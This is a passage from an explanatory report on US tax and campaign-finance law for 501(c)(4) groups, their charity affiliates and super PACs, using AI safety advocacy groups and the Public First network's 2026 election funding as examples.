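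Freedom Path also couldn't tell which of its advertisements would count. The revenue ruling lists eleven factors but gives no guidance on how to weigh them, and its examples give conclusions without explaining them. One factor depends on what other people have said about the candidates. Cobb thought an unclear ceiling alone might not have made the standard unconstitutional. But the group had to guess both which spending counted and how much of it was allowed, and each uncertainty made the other worse.

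Relying on *Regan*, the government argued that courts should be less demanding about vague wording because losing an exemption only takes away a subsidy. Cobb instead followed *Big Mama Rag v. United States* (1980), in which the federal appeals court in Washington struck down a vague tax definition of "educational" that the IRS had used to deny charity status to a feminist newspaper. Although Congress may decline to subsidize campaign speech, the IRS may not grant exemptions under rules so vague that officials can favor groups they agree with.

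In 2013, a Treasury inspector general found that the IRS had selected applications for extra scrutiny based on names such as "Tea Party" or the groups' policy positions. Of the 199 applications for 501(c)(4) status that received additional review, about three-quarters came from conservative-leaning groups and less than 5 percent from liberal or progressive ones. Cobb had no specific evidence that the IRS had singled out Freedom Path, but its application was pending at the time and faced similar delays.

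The decision applies only to Freedom Path. Cobb noted that the revenue ruling might be constitutional in other cases if the IRS paired it with a clear and consistent ceiling. Wagenmaker & Oberly's *Freedom Path’s Section 501(c)(4) Journey Continues* advises other groups to expect the IRS to keep using its existing test, and not to rely on the 49 percent figure. Freedom Path did not win its exemption, because Cobb still had to decide what standard should replace the vague one.

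### Why the IRS can't write a clearer rule

The IRS proposed clearer rules in November 2013, after the inspector general's report, but never finished them. In December 2015, Congress attached a condition to the agency's funding (an appropriations rider) that bars the Treasury and the IRS from issuing or revising any general guidance on whether a group operates exclusively for social welfare. Congress has renewed the rider repeatedly, and it was still in force when Cobb ruled.

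The rider also requires the IRS to use the standards and definitions in effect on January 1, 2010. Cobb would normally have sent Freedom Path's application back to the agency for a new decision, but the IRS might have felt obliged to apply the same standards she had just found unconstitutional. She therefore kept the case and asked both sides to propose better standards.

The IRS can still rule on an individual group, since the rider covers only guidance "not limited to a particular taxpayer." Since 2016, a new 501(c)(4) has only had to notify the IRS that it exists, but it may also apply for a letter confirming its exemption. Leddy's *Cloudy Future for 501(c)(4) Orgs* reports lawyers' advice that a group can generally rely on such a letter indefinitely unless its work changes materially. Elias Law Group's *New Development on Section 501(c)(4) Exemption Standard* suggests stating in the application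 that the group plans more than a small amount of election work. Approval then gives the group good protection, but applying also invites scrutiny, and Freedom Path waited nine years for a final answer.

### The tests now before the court

Freedom Path mainly proposes that all civic speech, including speech that supports a candidate, be treated as promoting social welfare. A 501(c)(4) could then spend all its money on elections. Alternatively, Freedom Path proposes a limit of 49 percent. It had earlier asked Judge Cobb to count only express advocacy, meaning explicit appeals to elect or defeat a candidate, as election activity, or at most to include advertisements that amount to the same thing.

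Cobb had already found a ceiling near half reasonable. In ordinary English, a group's primary activity is its main one, so a group can't have two. Section 527 covers organizations whose primary purpose is to influence elections, so if a 501(c)(4) could do only an insubstantial amount of election work, a group that devoted 30 percent of its budget to elections would fit neither category. Cobb was less persuaded by the express advocacy test, which comes from cases about restrictions on campaign spending. Congress has also specifically said that election law's rules on "electioneering communications" do not change the meaning of campaign intervention in tax law.

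The IRS wants to allow election work only when it is "no substantial part" of what a 501(c)(4) does. It rejects any fixed percentage but has said the limit is well below 49 percent. An advertisement would count as election work if it supports or opposes a candidate, and the IRS would use the revenue ruling's factors to help decide whether it does.

Donald Tobin, a law professor at the University of Maryland, also favors a low limit, but a precise one. His brief, summarized in TaxProf Blog's *Freedom Path v. IRS Amicus Brief*, proposes combining a percentage with a fixed threshold amount. A percentage alone would do little to restrain the biggest groups. Future Forward USA Action, a 501(c)(4) that backed Joe Biden and then Kamala Harris, provided more than $304 million in the 2024 elections, and 5 percent of a budget that size is about $15 million.

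Campaign Legal Center argues that the statute permits none of these tests because "exclusively" means "solely," so a 501(c)(4) may do no campaign work at all. Congress used "primarily" in Section 527 and "exclusively" in Section 501(c)(4), and presumably meant different things by them. A group that wants to take part in elections could set up a separate political organization under Section 527, as many already do, and disclose its donors.

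The government replies that Congress taxes the election spending of 501(c)(4) groups, which would be odd if it had banned that spending. The ethics groups answer, fairly, that the code also taxes embezzled money, and taxing something doesn't make it lawful. The 1974 Senate committee report is harder for them to explain away, because the committee expressly recognized that 501(c)(4) groups could take part in campaigns. The dictionary meaning of the statute's words favors the ethics groups, but a court that agreed with them would have to overturn a position the IRS has taken since the 1960s.

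The government again opposed a bright-line test at a hearing on May 12, 2026 (Glover 2026, *US Asks Court To Reject Bright-Line IRS Political Activity Test*). That hearing is the latest entry in Law360's *Freedom Path, Inc v. Internal Revenue Service et al*, and no ruling on the new proposals appears to have come out by early December. Cobb's decision will not bind the IRS in other groups' cases, but, according to Leddy, lawyers at Elias Law Group expect the agency to use it as informal guidance.

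### The stricter test in *Memorial Hermann*

The Fifth Circuit had taken a different approach eleven months before the *Freedom Path* ruling, in a case unrelated to elections. A Houston organization that coordinated medical care wanted 501(c)(4) status, but about four-fifths of its patients had private insurance through their employers. The court decided that the organization mainly benefited insurers and health care providers.

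Haynes (2024), writing for the court in *Memorial Hermann Accountable Care Organization v. Commissioner of Internal Revenue*, held that a single nonexempt purpose disqualifies a 501(c)(4) if it is "substantial in nature," however much good the group does otherwise. The test comes from a 1945 Supreme Court case, *Better Business Bureau v. United States*, and courts already apply it to charities. Since the sections on charities and social welfare groups both use "operated exclusively," Haynes saw no reason to read them differently. The Supreme Court had also ruled a few months earlier, in *Loper Bright Enterprises v. Raimondo*, that judges need not defer to an agency's interpretation of a statute, so the Treasury's word "primarily" did not settle the question.

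Since campaign intervention is not a social welfare purpose, the same reasoning would sharply limit election work. According to Elias Law Group, about 5 percent is generally safe and 16 to 20 percent is substantial. These are the usual figures, and they match those for charities' lobbying under the default test. The Fifth Circuit set no percentage limit, and the 49 percent that Covington says it rejected does not appear in the opinion. In a footnote, however, the court noted that more than a third of the organization's revenue came from commercial contracts and treated this as further evidence of a substantial nonexempt purpose.

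The decision is a limited precedent for political groups because it did not involve free speech and, as Haynes noted, the organization would have lost under the "primarily" test too. But the Tax Court cited the decision in October 2025 when it denied exemption to a homeowners' association, so the stricter test has begun to spread.

A group that challenges the IRS over its exemption can choose among the Tax Court, the Court of Federal Claims and the federal district court in Washington. Freedom Path is based in Texas but brought its current suit in Washington, where the Fifth Circuit's decision isn't binding. An AI group with substantial election spending would probably sue there too, but the appeals court in Washington hasn't decided the question and could agree with the Fifth Circuit.

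*Memorial Hermann* poses much less risk to ARI and Encode, which concentrate on legislation, because lobbying for the public good still counts as social welfare work under the stricter test. Public First Action faces more risk, since money that a 501(c)(4) gives to a super PAC counts as election spending.

### What a restricted gift does to the ceiling

The ceiling on election spending is usually a share of total spending, so a group can spend more on elections if it also spends more on other work. Under a 49 percent ceiling, a 501(c)(4) that spends $60 million in a year, all from unrestricted gifts, may put $29.4 million into elections.

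Now a donor gives another $40 million that the group may use only for public education about AI. If the group spends it all that year, its total spending rises to $100 million and the ceiling to $49 million. The group can't spend the restricted money on election work, but it can spend up to $49 million of its unrestricted gifts on it.

| Ceiling | Election work before the gift | Election work after the gift | Increase |
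|---|---|---|---|
| 49% | $29.4 million | $49 million | $19.6 million |
| 40% | $24 million | $40 million | $16 million |
| 10% | $6 million | $10 million | $4 million |
| 5% | $3 million | $5 million | $2 million |

Under the 49 percent ceiling, the $40 million gift for education raises the group's social welfare spending by only $20.4 million, from $30.6 million to $51 million. Because the donor is now paying for the education, the group can move $19.6 million of its own money from social welfare to elections. The donor can truthfully say that the gift paid for no election work, even though it made almost $20 million of additional election work possible. Under a 10 percent ceiling, the same gift raises social welfare spending by $36 million.

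A group cannot spend more on elections than it has in unrestricted money. Under a 49 percent ceiling, a group with $60 million in unrestricted money could spend all of it on elections if it also received about $62.4 million in education-only gifts. Under a 10 percent ceiling, it would need $540 million in those gifts.

These sums assume the IRS agrees with the group about what counts as education. Suppose the group spends exactly $49 million on elections, and the IRS later decides that $5 million of its education advertisements were also campaign intervention. Election work would then be 54 percent of its spending, and the group could lose its 501(c)(4) status. It might also have broken its promise to the donor. A group that receives a large restricted gift would be wise to leave a margin, especially if its educational advertisements mention candidates.

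This calculation matters in practice because Anthropic has placed restrictions on gifts to Public First Action. A group must also watch the FEC's separate test for political committees, which it could meet while staying within the tax ceiling.

### The tax on election spending

A 501(c)(4) that stays below the ceiling may still owe tax under Section 527(f) if it spends money on elections. The tax is 21 percent of its election spending or its net investment income for the year, whichever is smaller. Investment income includes interest, dividends and gains on assets the group sells, but not donations.

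If the group that spends $29.4 million on elections earned $1.5 million in interest that year, and had no other investment income or related costs, it would owe $315,000. A group with no investment income would owe nothing, however much it spent on elections. The tax prevents a group from using untaxed investment income for politics, but it does little to discourage election spending by groups that quickly spend their donations.

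The tax matters more when donors give shares. The employee in the earlier example owed no tax on her $950,000 gain when she gave $1 million of shares to a 501(c)(4). If the group sells the shares for $1 million, the gain becomes part of its investment income. If its election spending that year is at least as large as its total investment income, it owes $199,500 on the gain. That is almost as much as the roughly $226,000 the employee might have owed had she given the shares to a super PAC. If the group spends only $100,000 on elections, its tax cannot exceed $21,000.

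The IRS can revoke a group's exemption if election work becomes its primary activity, even if the group pays the tax. A group can avoid the tax on some election work by setting up a separate fund under Section 527 and having donors give to it directly. But if the group moves its own investment income into the fund, the transfer counts as election spending and the group can owe the tax.

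## How can a charity and its 501(c)(4) affiliate share staff, money and a name?

Many advocacy groups, in AI safety and elsewhere, run a charity and a 501(c)(4) side by side. The two may share an office, employees and most of a name. But the charity may not pay for any of its affiliate's election work, and any money it puts into the affiliate's lobbying generally counts toward its own lobbying limit.

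### Why the pairs exist

The group that lost *Regan v. Taxation With Representation* had grown out of a charity, which published a journal and brought lawsuits, and its 501(c)(4) affiliate, which lobbied. It wanted to do all of this work as a single charity. The U.S. Supreme Court ruled against it and pointed out that it could return to using two organizations.

The group and some of its supporters feared that the IRS would attach so many conditions to affiliates that charities could not use them. The Court found no such conditions and said the IRS apparently required only that the two groups incorporate separately and keep records showing that deductible gifts did not pay for lobbying.

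Justice Harry Blackmun, joined by two colleagues, agreed with the result only because charities had this option. He wrote that the option works only if a charity can speak through its affiliate. If the IRS tried to limit a charity's control over its affiliate's lobbying, the First Amendment problems "would be insurmountable," because letting someone else speak doesn't answer a person's objection to a restriction on his own speech. Blackmun was writing about lobbying, and his opinion isn't binding. But the appeals court in *Branch Ministries* used similar reasoning about elections, noting that the church could speak through a related 501(c)(4).

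### Boards and control

The IRS has published little about how to run a charity and its 501(c)(4) affiliate together, so most groups follow lawyers' advice. *The Connection* (Schadler and Ratliff, 2024), a guide for advocacy groups, recommends that each organization have its own board, officers, bank account, books and tax return. The boards may meet one after the other on the same morning if they keep separate minutes.

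How far the boards may overlap depends on what the affiliate does. If it only lobbies, the same people can serve on both boards with little risk, because a charity may lobby too. If it endorses candidates, Schadler and Ratliff advise that at least some of the charity's directors, and ideally a majority, stay off the affiliate's board.

The IRS generally doesn't attribute an affiliate's acts to the charity unless the affiliate is a "mere arm, agent, instrumentality, or integral part" of it, according to a training text quoted in the guide. In a 2020 private ruling, however, the IRS attributed campaign work to a charity whose for-profit subsidiary sponsored a political committee. It did so even though the charity had promised separate accounts, market rates for mailing lists, and a resolution keeping its directors out of the committee, according to *Charity Ruled Engaged in Campaign Activity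 by Operation of Subsidiary*. Schadler and Ratliff consider the ruling inconsistent with established law, and it isn't a precedent. They also note that this charity owned the subsidiary outright and appointed its board, an arrangement most charities don't have with their 501(c)(4) affiliates. Still, a charity whose affiliate endorses candidates would be wise not to choose the affiliate's whole board.

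### One employee, two organizations

Suppose an AI charity has five employees. One earns $120,000, and her benefits and payroll taxes cost another $30,000. She spends 60 percent of her time on the charity's research and 40 percent on the affiliate's endorsements. The other four work only for the charity. Rent and other overhead come to $200,000 a year.

| Cost | Total | Charity's share | Affiliate's share |
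|---|---|---|---|
| Her salary | $120,000 | $72,000 | $48,000 |
| Her benefits and payroll taxes | $30,000 | $18,000 | $12,000 |
| Rent and overhead | $200,000 | $184,000 | $16,000 |
| **Total** | **$350,000** | **$274,000** | **$76,000** |

If one member of a five-person staff spends 40 percent of her time working for the affiliate, the affiliate pays 40 percent of her salary but only 8 percent of the rent and overhead, because that work takes up 8 percent of the staff's total time. The IRS doesn't prescribe a formula, so the two organizations could divide the rent by payroll or floor space instead, as long as the method is reasonable and they write it down. If the charity's director spends two hours a week supervising the affiliate's endorsements, the affiliate owes a share of the director's pay as well.

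A written cost-sharing agreement sets out these terms, and timesheets support them. Schadler and Ratliff's sample timesheet has separate codes for education, direct lobbying, grassroots lobbying, and federal and state election work. They would accept a fixed percentage for an employee whose work is steady. A fixed percentage would be unwise for someone who works on endorsements, because she might spend 10 percent of her time on them in March and 90 percent in October.

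If the charity pays all the bills first, the affiliate owes it an average of about $6,300 a month. The IRS has set no deadline for repayment, but Alliance for Justice's *Sample Agreement* suggests 30 to 60 days. After six months without repayment, the charity would have advanced $38,000 for election work. In a 1996 memorandum, the IRS treated a charity's loan to a related group as a political contribution, regardless of the interest rate, because the charity had done nothing to keep the money out of campaigns. By that reasoning, the charity could owe $3,800 in excise tax and could lose its tax exemption.

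Paying too little causes the same problem. If the affiliate pays its $48,000 share of the salary but not benefits, rent or overhead, the charity has spent $28,000 on endorsements. It could owe $2,800, and another $28,000 if it doesn't correct the violation, normally by collecting the money from the affiliate. If the employee had been lobbying instead, the unpaid $28,000 would ordinarily just count toward the charity's lobbying limit.

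The affiliate can avoid the risk by paying in advance and, when a cost is hard to divide, it should pay the larger amount. It could also become the employer and bill the charity $90,000 for the employee's research. If the charity then paid late, the affiliate would be short of money, which is harmless for tax purposes because a 501(c)(4) may subsidize a charity without limit. The employee might object because the federal program that forgives student loans for public-service workers generally covers employees of charities but not of 501(c)(4) groups.

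### Names, lists and websites

The two organizations may have similar names and logos, but the public should be able to tell them apart. Schadler and Ratliff advise against identical acronyms. Americans for Responsible Innovation and the Center for Responsible Innovation, for example, are abbreviated differently. The group that owns the name can license it to the other, which gives the owner some protection if the other group's board later changes direction.

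A charity's mailing list is an asset that deductible gifts helped to build, so an affiliate that wants it for lobbying or fundraising must pay the market price. If the charity charges outsiders $75 per thousand names, the affiliate would pay $3,000 to use a list of 40,000. The charity may lend the list for free if the affiliate is mailing an educational study that the charity could have mailed itself. The two may also swap lists of equal value. The charity may not build a voter database just to rent it to the affiliate; it must make substantial use of the database in its own programs. Using such a database for partisan work raises questions that the IRS has barely addressed, even if the affiliate pays.

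Research is easier to share. Bolder Advocacy's *Navigating the Gray* (2018) advises that a 501(c)(4) may use a charity's report if the charity wrote it for a real purpose of its own and made it public. The affiliate could therefore give senators the charity's study of AI-enabled cyberattacks while lobbying for a bill. Schadler and Ratliff are stricter about elections. They say a charity may not let its affiliate use the charity's educational materials, especially voting records, for partisan work. An affiliate that wants to publish a scorecard with its endorsements should compile its own.

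Both groups may work on the same issue at the same time. A charity that has explained the dangers of AI to the public for years doesn't have to stop when its affiliate starts endorsing candidates over AI policy. But it should have its own reasons for the work and would do well to avoid the affiliate's slogans. Nonpartisan voter registration is much riskier if the charity does it in districts where the affiliate is campaigning.

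Websites have caused the most trouble. In a ruling released in 2009, the IRS found that a charity had intervened in a campaign when its site hosted its affiliate's endorsements. The endorsements appeared only on pages with the affiliate's name and logo, and the affiliate paid its share of the costs, but the charity's logo was on every page. Caplin & Drysdale's *IRS Articulates New Standards for Nonprofit Websites* concludes that careful labeling and cost allocation are not enough to protect a charity online. An affiliate that endorses candidates should therefore have its own site.

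A plain link from the charity's site to the affiliate's home page is less risky. In 2008 the IRS said it would not pursue cases over such links for the time being, although a link inviting readers to "see our endorsed candidates" could still be a violation. The IRS has said little about social media. If the two groups want to share an account and the affiliate endorses candidates, Schadler and Ratliff prefer that the affiliate own and pay for it. The affiliate can post the charity's research there, but the charity shouldn't repost the affiliate's endorsements.

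A charity and its 501(c)(4) affiliate may also raise money together, dividing the costs in proportion to what each receives. Their joint fundraising letter must state that gifts to the 501(c)(4) are not deductible. They shouldn't use the letter to raise money for elections, because the charity would then be using its reputation to support a campaign.

### What the charity may grant to its affiliate

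A charity may pay its affiliate to do work that the charity could do itself, such as a study of AI-enabled cyberattacks and a conference about it. Schadler and Ratliff recommend a written agreement with a budget, a schedule, a list of permitted uses and regular reports. They advise against paying for the affiliate's fundraising or general overhead. The payment is a "controlled grant" and doesn't count toward an electing charity's lobbying limit if the charity restricts it to a specific project that serves the charity's non-lobbying purposes and keeps records showing that the affiliate complied.

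The agreement must also bar the affiliate from using any of the money in elections. The ban on campaign activity by charities has no minimum amount, so a charity risks its exemption by making even a small general-support gift to an affiliate that endorses candidates.

A charity may pay for its affiliate's lobbying within the charity's own lobbying limits. But if the grant agreement bars election work without specifying the kind of lobbying, the grant can count against those limits in the least favorable way. Treasury regulations for electing charities count it first as grassroots lobbying, up to the amount the affiliate spent on grassroots lobbying, and then as direct lobbying, up to the amount the affiliate spent on that. Any remainder doesn't count against the limits.

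The charity from earlier sections may spend $350,000 a year on lobbying, including up to $87,500 on grassroots lobbying. In this example, it does no lobbying itself and gives its affiliate $120,000. The affiliate spends $100,000 on grassroots lobbying and $400,000 on direct lobbying that year. The charity must count $100,000 of its grant as grassroots lobbying and $20,000 as direct lobbying, even if the affiliate spent the whole grant on meetings with senators. This puts the charity $12,500 over its grassroots limit, so it owes $3,125 in tax. If the grant agreement had allowed only $20,000 for grassroots lobbying and required records to prove it, the charity would have counted $20,000 as grassroots lobbying and $100,000 as direct lobbying, and would have owed no tax.

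Alliance for Justice's *Maximizing Your Advocacy* (2021) explains how a charity that hasn't reached its lobbying limit can fund lobbying by a 501(c)(4) affiliate. MIRI was about $418,000 under its limit in 2024. A charity in that position could grant that much to an affiliate for direct lobbying without owing tax, if its donors' terms allowed it.

A charity may also lend money to its 501(c)(4) affiliate, but not for election work. The charity should charge market interest, set a fixed term and take collateral, such as the affiliate's membership list. If the affiliate fails to repay, the loan begins to look like an improper gift. The affiliate may give the charity any amount for charitable work without a written agreement.

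### Two AI safety groups and their affiliates

The Center for AI Safety's affiliate, the Center for AI Safety Action Fund, dates from July 2023, according to Intellispect's summary of the fund's first tax return. *AISN #45*, the charity's newsletter reviewing its year, describes launching the Action Fund in 2024 as part of the charity's own advocacy. It also mentions that the Action Fund co-sponsored SB 1047, a California bill on the safety of the most powerful AI models.

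Dan Hendrycks, the charity's executive director, was also the Action Fund's unpaid president in 2023 and 2024, working there about five hours a week. According to Siviq's data from the 2024 return, the Action Fund also had four employees, including its own full-time executive director, and two voting board members, one of them independent. It spent $2.4 million that year, including $501,237 on outside lobbyists, and reported no campaign activity. Sharing leaders carries little risk when the affiliate only lobbies.

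The returns show little about money passing between the two. The Action Fund reported no contributions from related organizations in 2023, and in 2024 it answered "no" to the question of whether it had any related organizations. It could share a president with the charity and still answer "no", because the form defines "related" by control, and a shared president does not by itself amount to control. Groups that answer "yes" list their dealings with related organizations on Schedule R, according to the IRS's *Instructions for Schedule R (Form 990)* (2024). The Action Fund also received $98,798 in donated services or facilities in 2024. The return doesn't name the donor, which could have been the charity, a law firm working for free, or someone else.

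The Future of Life Institute's executive director sits on the boards of seven other nonprofits, according to its 2025 accounts. The institute pays salaries and other costs for some related organizations under cost-sharing agreements, and they owed it $1,125,225 at the end of 2025. The institute's *Audited Financial Statements* put the amount at $551,333 at the end of 2024 and $135,815 at the end of 2023.

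Most of the 2025 balance, $959,308, was due from the Future of Life Foundation. Future of Life Action and Research, whose name sounds the most like a lobbying affiliate's, owed only $2,883. The accounts do not give its tax status. These are balances on a single day, so they don't show whether any affiliate paid late. Slow repayment would matter much less for an affiliate that does charitable work than for one that endorses candidates.

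### Is the separation only on paper?

An outsider could fairly ask whether such a pair is really two organizations, because the same person may run both from the same office for the same cause. An IRS training text from 2000 mentions an exhibit from a congressional ethics investigation that listed 26 families of affiliated groups, including the Sierra Club, with each family sharing one address.

Money is also hard to keep separate, since a charity's research grant to its affiliate can free up the affiliate's own money for endorsements. An affiliate with a similar name benefits from the charity's reputation from its first day. Deductible gifts helped build that reputation, and a timesheet can't measure its value.

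The usual reply is that the rules only have to keep tax-deductible money out of campaigns. In the shared-employee example, a donor has to give the affiliate $76,000 to pay for the endorsements and gets no deduction. If the charity could pay for them instead, a donor whose deduction was worth 35 percent of the gift would save $26,600 in tax by giving the same amount. The separation prevents that subsidy even if both groups have the same director and opinions.

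This answer works well for costs the pair can measure, such as salaries and rent, but less well for reputation and for grants that free up the affiliate's own money. Congress could try to close those gaps by requiring unrelated boards or different names. For lobbying, however, those rules would face Blackmun's objection, because a charity that couldn't control its affiliate would no longer be speaking through it.

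## How does money reach super PACs, and who is barred from giving it?

The IRS counts a 501(c)(4)'s gift to a super PAC as election spending, so the gift doesn't let the nonprofit spend more on elections. But a super PAC has no limit on its own election spending, and it can raise money directly from people who want to influence elections. By the end of September 2026, Public First Action had given about $24.3 million to its three super PACs, and individual donors had given them roughly $4 million more.

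### How two court decisions created super PACs

Until 2010, a corporation could not use its own money to urge people to vote for or against a federal candidate. An individual acting alone could spend any amount on such appeals, but could give only $5,000 a year to a political committee that made them.

In January 2010, the Supreme Court ended the ban on corporate campaign spending in *Citizens United*. It held that the government may restrict campaign spending only to prevent corruption or its appearance, and that an advertisement doesn't corrupt a candidate who had no part in it. Two months later, in *SpeechNow.org v. FEC*, the federal appeals court in Washington applied the same reasoning to donations. SpeechNow wanted to collect large gifts from individuals and spend them on advertisements about candidates, without giving to any candidate. The court held that Congress may not cap those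 gifts, because if the advertisements can't corrupt anyone, neither can the gifts that pay for them. It still required SpeechNow to register and report its donors. That summer, the FEC agreed that such committees could also take unlimited money from corporations and unions.

A company can give millions to a super PAC but nothing to a congressional campaign. Bellan (2026), in *Anthropic-funded group backs candidate attacked by rival AI super PAC*, lists the AI search company Perplexity among the backers of the super PAC Leading the Future. Koltai (2026), in *Inside the Secretive World of Campaign Ads Funded by AI Super PACs*, reports that Leading the Future's network received $125 million from Greg Brockman, his wife Anna, Andreessen Horowitz and the firm's founders. Leading the Future passed $20 million each to Think Big, which supports Democrats, and American Mission, which supports Republicans.

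The main limits on federal giving in 2026 were these:

| Donor | To a federal candidate | To a super PAC | To a 501(c)(4) for lobbying |
|---|---|---|---|
| US citizen or permanent resident | $3,500 per election | Unlimited | Unlimited |
| US company with no federal contract | Barred | Unlimited | Unlimited |
| US company with a federal contract | Barred | Barred | Unlimited |
| Foreign national | Barred | Barred | Unlimited |
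| 501(c)(3) public charity | Barred | Barred | Within its own lobbying limits |

Campaign Legal Center's *The AI Industry's Influence Operation* (2026) argues that the courts were wrong to think that independent spending is harmless. A new member of Congress knows which industry paid for the advertisements that helped her win, and which could pay for her opponent's in the next election, even if she never spoke to the donors. The center wants the rulings overturned and, until then, wants much stricter rules on independence to be enforced. Its objection applies equally to money from AI safety donors and from AI investors.

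### What counts as coordination

The legal case for unlimited gifts depends on the super PAC's independence from candidates. When a committee reports an independent expenditure, its treasurer must certify under penalty of perjury that it did not act "in cooperation, consultation, or concert with, or at the request or suggestion of" a candidate, a party or their agents. America PAC's *24/48 Hour Report of Independent Expenditures* (2026) includes this wording, which is part of the FEC's standard form.

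If a group coordinates an advertisement with a campaign, the FEC treats the cost as a contribution to the candidate. In June 2026, Jobs and Democracy PAC's *24/48 Hour Report of Independent Expenditures* (2026) listed $421,789 of television and digital advertising for Alex Bores, a New York assemblyman who had written AI safety legislation and was running for Congress. If Bores's campaign had asked for those advertisements, the spending would have been an illegal contribution, because super PACs may not contribute to candidates.

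The FEC's test for a coordinated advertisement has three parts, and an advertisement must meet all of them:

- Someone other than the campaign pays for it.
- Its content is related to the election. An explicit appeal to vote for or against a candidate qualifies, and so does an advertisement that merely names a House or Senate candidate, if it reaches that candidate's voters within 90 days of the election.
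- The campaign was involved in certain ways. It may have requested the advertisement, helped decide what it said or where it ran, or discussed its own plans with the group in detail. The group may also have used inside information from a vendor or former staff member who had worked for the campaign in the previous 120 days.

People in AI policy move easily between campaigns and advocacy groups, so coordination through former staff is a realistic risk. Suppose a candidate pays an analyst to write her AI platform, and the analyst joins a super PAC a month later. The super PAC may quote the platform, which is public. But if the analyst tells the super PAC that the campaign's private polling found suburban parents worried about chatbots, and the super PAC uses this to design its advertisements, it has probably coordinated with the campaign.

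Many kinds of cooperation are still legal. A campaign can post the message it wants voters to hear on its website, where any super PAC can read it. In a 2024 advisory opinion for Texas Majority PAC, the FEC decided that its rules on coordinated communications don't cover door-to-door canvassing, so a super PAC may plan its canvassing directly with a candidate. Two super PACs may share plans with each other, as long as neither passes on a candidate's requests or private information.

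### What *NRSC v. FEC* changed

On June 30, 2026, the Supreme Court struck down Congress's limits on how much political parties could spend in coordination with their candidates. Republican Party committees and two Republican politicians, one of them JD Vance, had brought the case, *NRSC v. FEC*.

The Court had upheld the limits in 2001, partly because a donor who had given a candidate the legal maximum could give much more to the party, which could then spend it as the candidate wished. FEC's *Supreme Court finds limits on coordinated party expenditures unconstitutional* (2026) explains why the Court changed its mind. The Court now recognizes only one kind of corruption, the exchange of a contribution for an official act, as a reason to limit campaign money. It also thought other rules were enough to stop donors from evading the limits on gifts to candidates. A gift to a party that is earmarked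 for a candidate counts toward the donor's limit for that candidate, and parties must publicly report their donors.

Before the ruling, a national party could spend only $65,300 in coordination with most House nominees. It can now spend any amount, but gifts to the party are still limited. An individual may give a national party committee up to $44,300 a year for its general account, and a corporation may give it nothing. Hong, Ricciardelli and colleagues, in *NRSC v. FEC*, expect parties to become more attractive to donors and to raise more money jointly with candidates. They don't expect donors to abandon super PACs and 501(c)(4) groups, which can accept gifts of any size.

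The ruling left the coordination rules for outside groups unchanged, so Public First Action and its super PACs still could not plan advertisements with candidates. A donor who cares mainly about AI has little reason to give to a party instead. The party chooses which nominees to help, and a donor who insists that the money go to a candidate who favors AI safeguards has earmarked the gift. Coordinated party spending also supports nominees in general elections, while most of the AI money went to primaries. *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms* (Sledge, 2026) counts $50.7 million from the Public First and Leading the Future networks in primaries, and finds that only 5 percent of the AI groups' direct spending had gone to contested general-election races by late October.

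### When a 501(c)(4) becomes a political committee

Election law could also require a 501(c)(4) to register as a political committee, regardless of how the IRS treats it. It would then have to report its finances regularly and publicly name everyone who gave it more than $200 in a year.

The statute defines a political committee as any group that raises or spends more than $1,000 a year to influence federal elections. In *Buckley v. Valeo* (1976), the Supreme Court worried that this would cover groups that mostly discuss policy, so it limited the definition to groups that a candidate controls or whose "major purpose" is nominating or electing candidates. The FEC determines a group's major purpose case by case from its public statements, fundraising appeals and spending. It has never set a percentage, although lawyers often assume that a group risks being classified as a political committee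 once election activity reaches half of its spending.

This test resembles the IRS's primary-activity test, but a group can pass one and fail the other, partly because the IRS also counts work in state and local races. FEC commissioners have disagreed about whether to count ads that criticize a candidate without telling people how to vote. In 2016, a federal judge in Washington ruled that the agency could not exclude all such ads from the count.

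A 501(c)(4) that buys no advertisements can still face the test for political committee status if it gives to super PACs. New Models, a conservative 501(c)(4), gave roughly two-thirds of its 2012 spending to super PACs. The FEC's lawyers thought it should have registered as a political committee, but the commissioners split evenly and closed the case. Those who voted against pursuing it looked at the group's spending over its whole life, of which the 2012 gifts were a much smaller part.

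Public First Action began only in late 2025, so it has almost no earlier spending to include in such a calculation. Its $24.3 million in gifts to super PACs would be less than half of its spending only if it spent more than $48.6 million, which it could well do. Axios' *AI safeguards group Public First Action says it has raised $80 million* reported on the group's fundraising before Anthropic made its second $20 million gift. If the group spends the combined $100 million, the transfers will be about a quarter of the total, although its own advertisements about federal candidates might add to that share. The FEC's profile *PUBLIC FIRST ACTION INC* classifies the group as a filer of electioneering communications (broadcast advertisements that name a candidate near an election), not as a political committee.

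### Where the Public First network's money came from

Public First Action made its first known transfer on December 24, 2025, giving $50,000 to Defending Our Values, its Republican super PAC. It began sending much larger sums in February 2026. The table combines transfer dates from Citation Needed with totals from Transformer's *AI Campaign Finance Tracker* (2026), Transformer's *Defending Our Values PAC* (2026) and Axios' *Pro-AI super PAC keeps $31M ready for the midterms*. The split of the February transfers is inferred from the amounts.

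| Public First Action's gifts to | Through March 2026 | April to June | July to September | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Jobs and Democracy PAC (Democrats) | About $2.7 million | Nearly $10 million | About $2.8 million | $15.4 million |
| Defending Our Values (Republicans) | About $1.9 million | At least $3 million | At most about $3 million | $7.9 million |
| Public First PAC (both parties) | $1 million | None | None | $1 million |

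The three committees together raised $34.1 million through September, but that counts $4.35 million twice because Public First PAC passed it on to the other two. Without the double counting, they raised about $29.7 million, a little over four-fifths of it from Public First Action. Spending figures run to the start of December. These totals leave out the money raised and spent around the general election, which is covered in the post-election reports due on December 3.

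Public First PAC mainly collected donations from individuals, who gave about $3.9 million, and ran no advertisements of its own. According to Transformer, the PAC's largest individual donor was Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, who gave $1 million on May 4. Peter Lofgren, a member of Anthropic's technical staff, gave $999,900, and four other Anthropic employees together gave about $1.2 million. Michael Cohen of the University of California gave $500,000, and Kate Woolverton of Google DeepMind gave $250,000. An OpenAI employee gave $5,000, although OpenAI's president was funding the other side.

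Many of these gifts came just before New York's June 23 primary. Between June 8 and June 11, four Anthropic employees gave Public First PAC about $2.15 million. On June 12, the PAC sent $2 million to Jobs and Democracy PAC, which was advertising for Bores. Public First (2026) reported these gifts on July 15, three weeks after the vote.

Jobs and Democracy PAC spent far more on Bores than on anyone else. By the end of March, it had spent nearly $470,000 on him and about $1.6 million on Representative Valerie Foushee of North Carolina, according to Axios' *AI influence network takes shape as cash piles up* (2026). Its June 10 filing showed a total of $3.9 million for Bores's race. Transformer puts the final total at $15.03 million, which means the PAC spent most of the money in the last two weeks. Citation Needed puts it at $13.2 million. By either figure, Bores's race accounted for about four-fifths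 of the PAC's spending on candidates.

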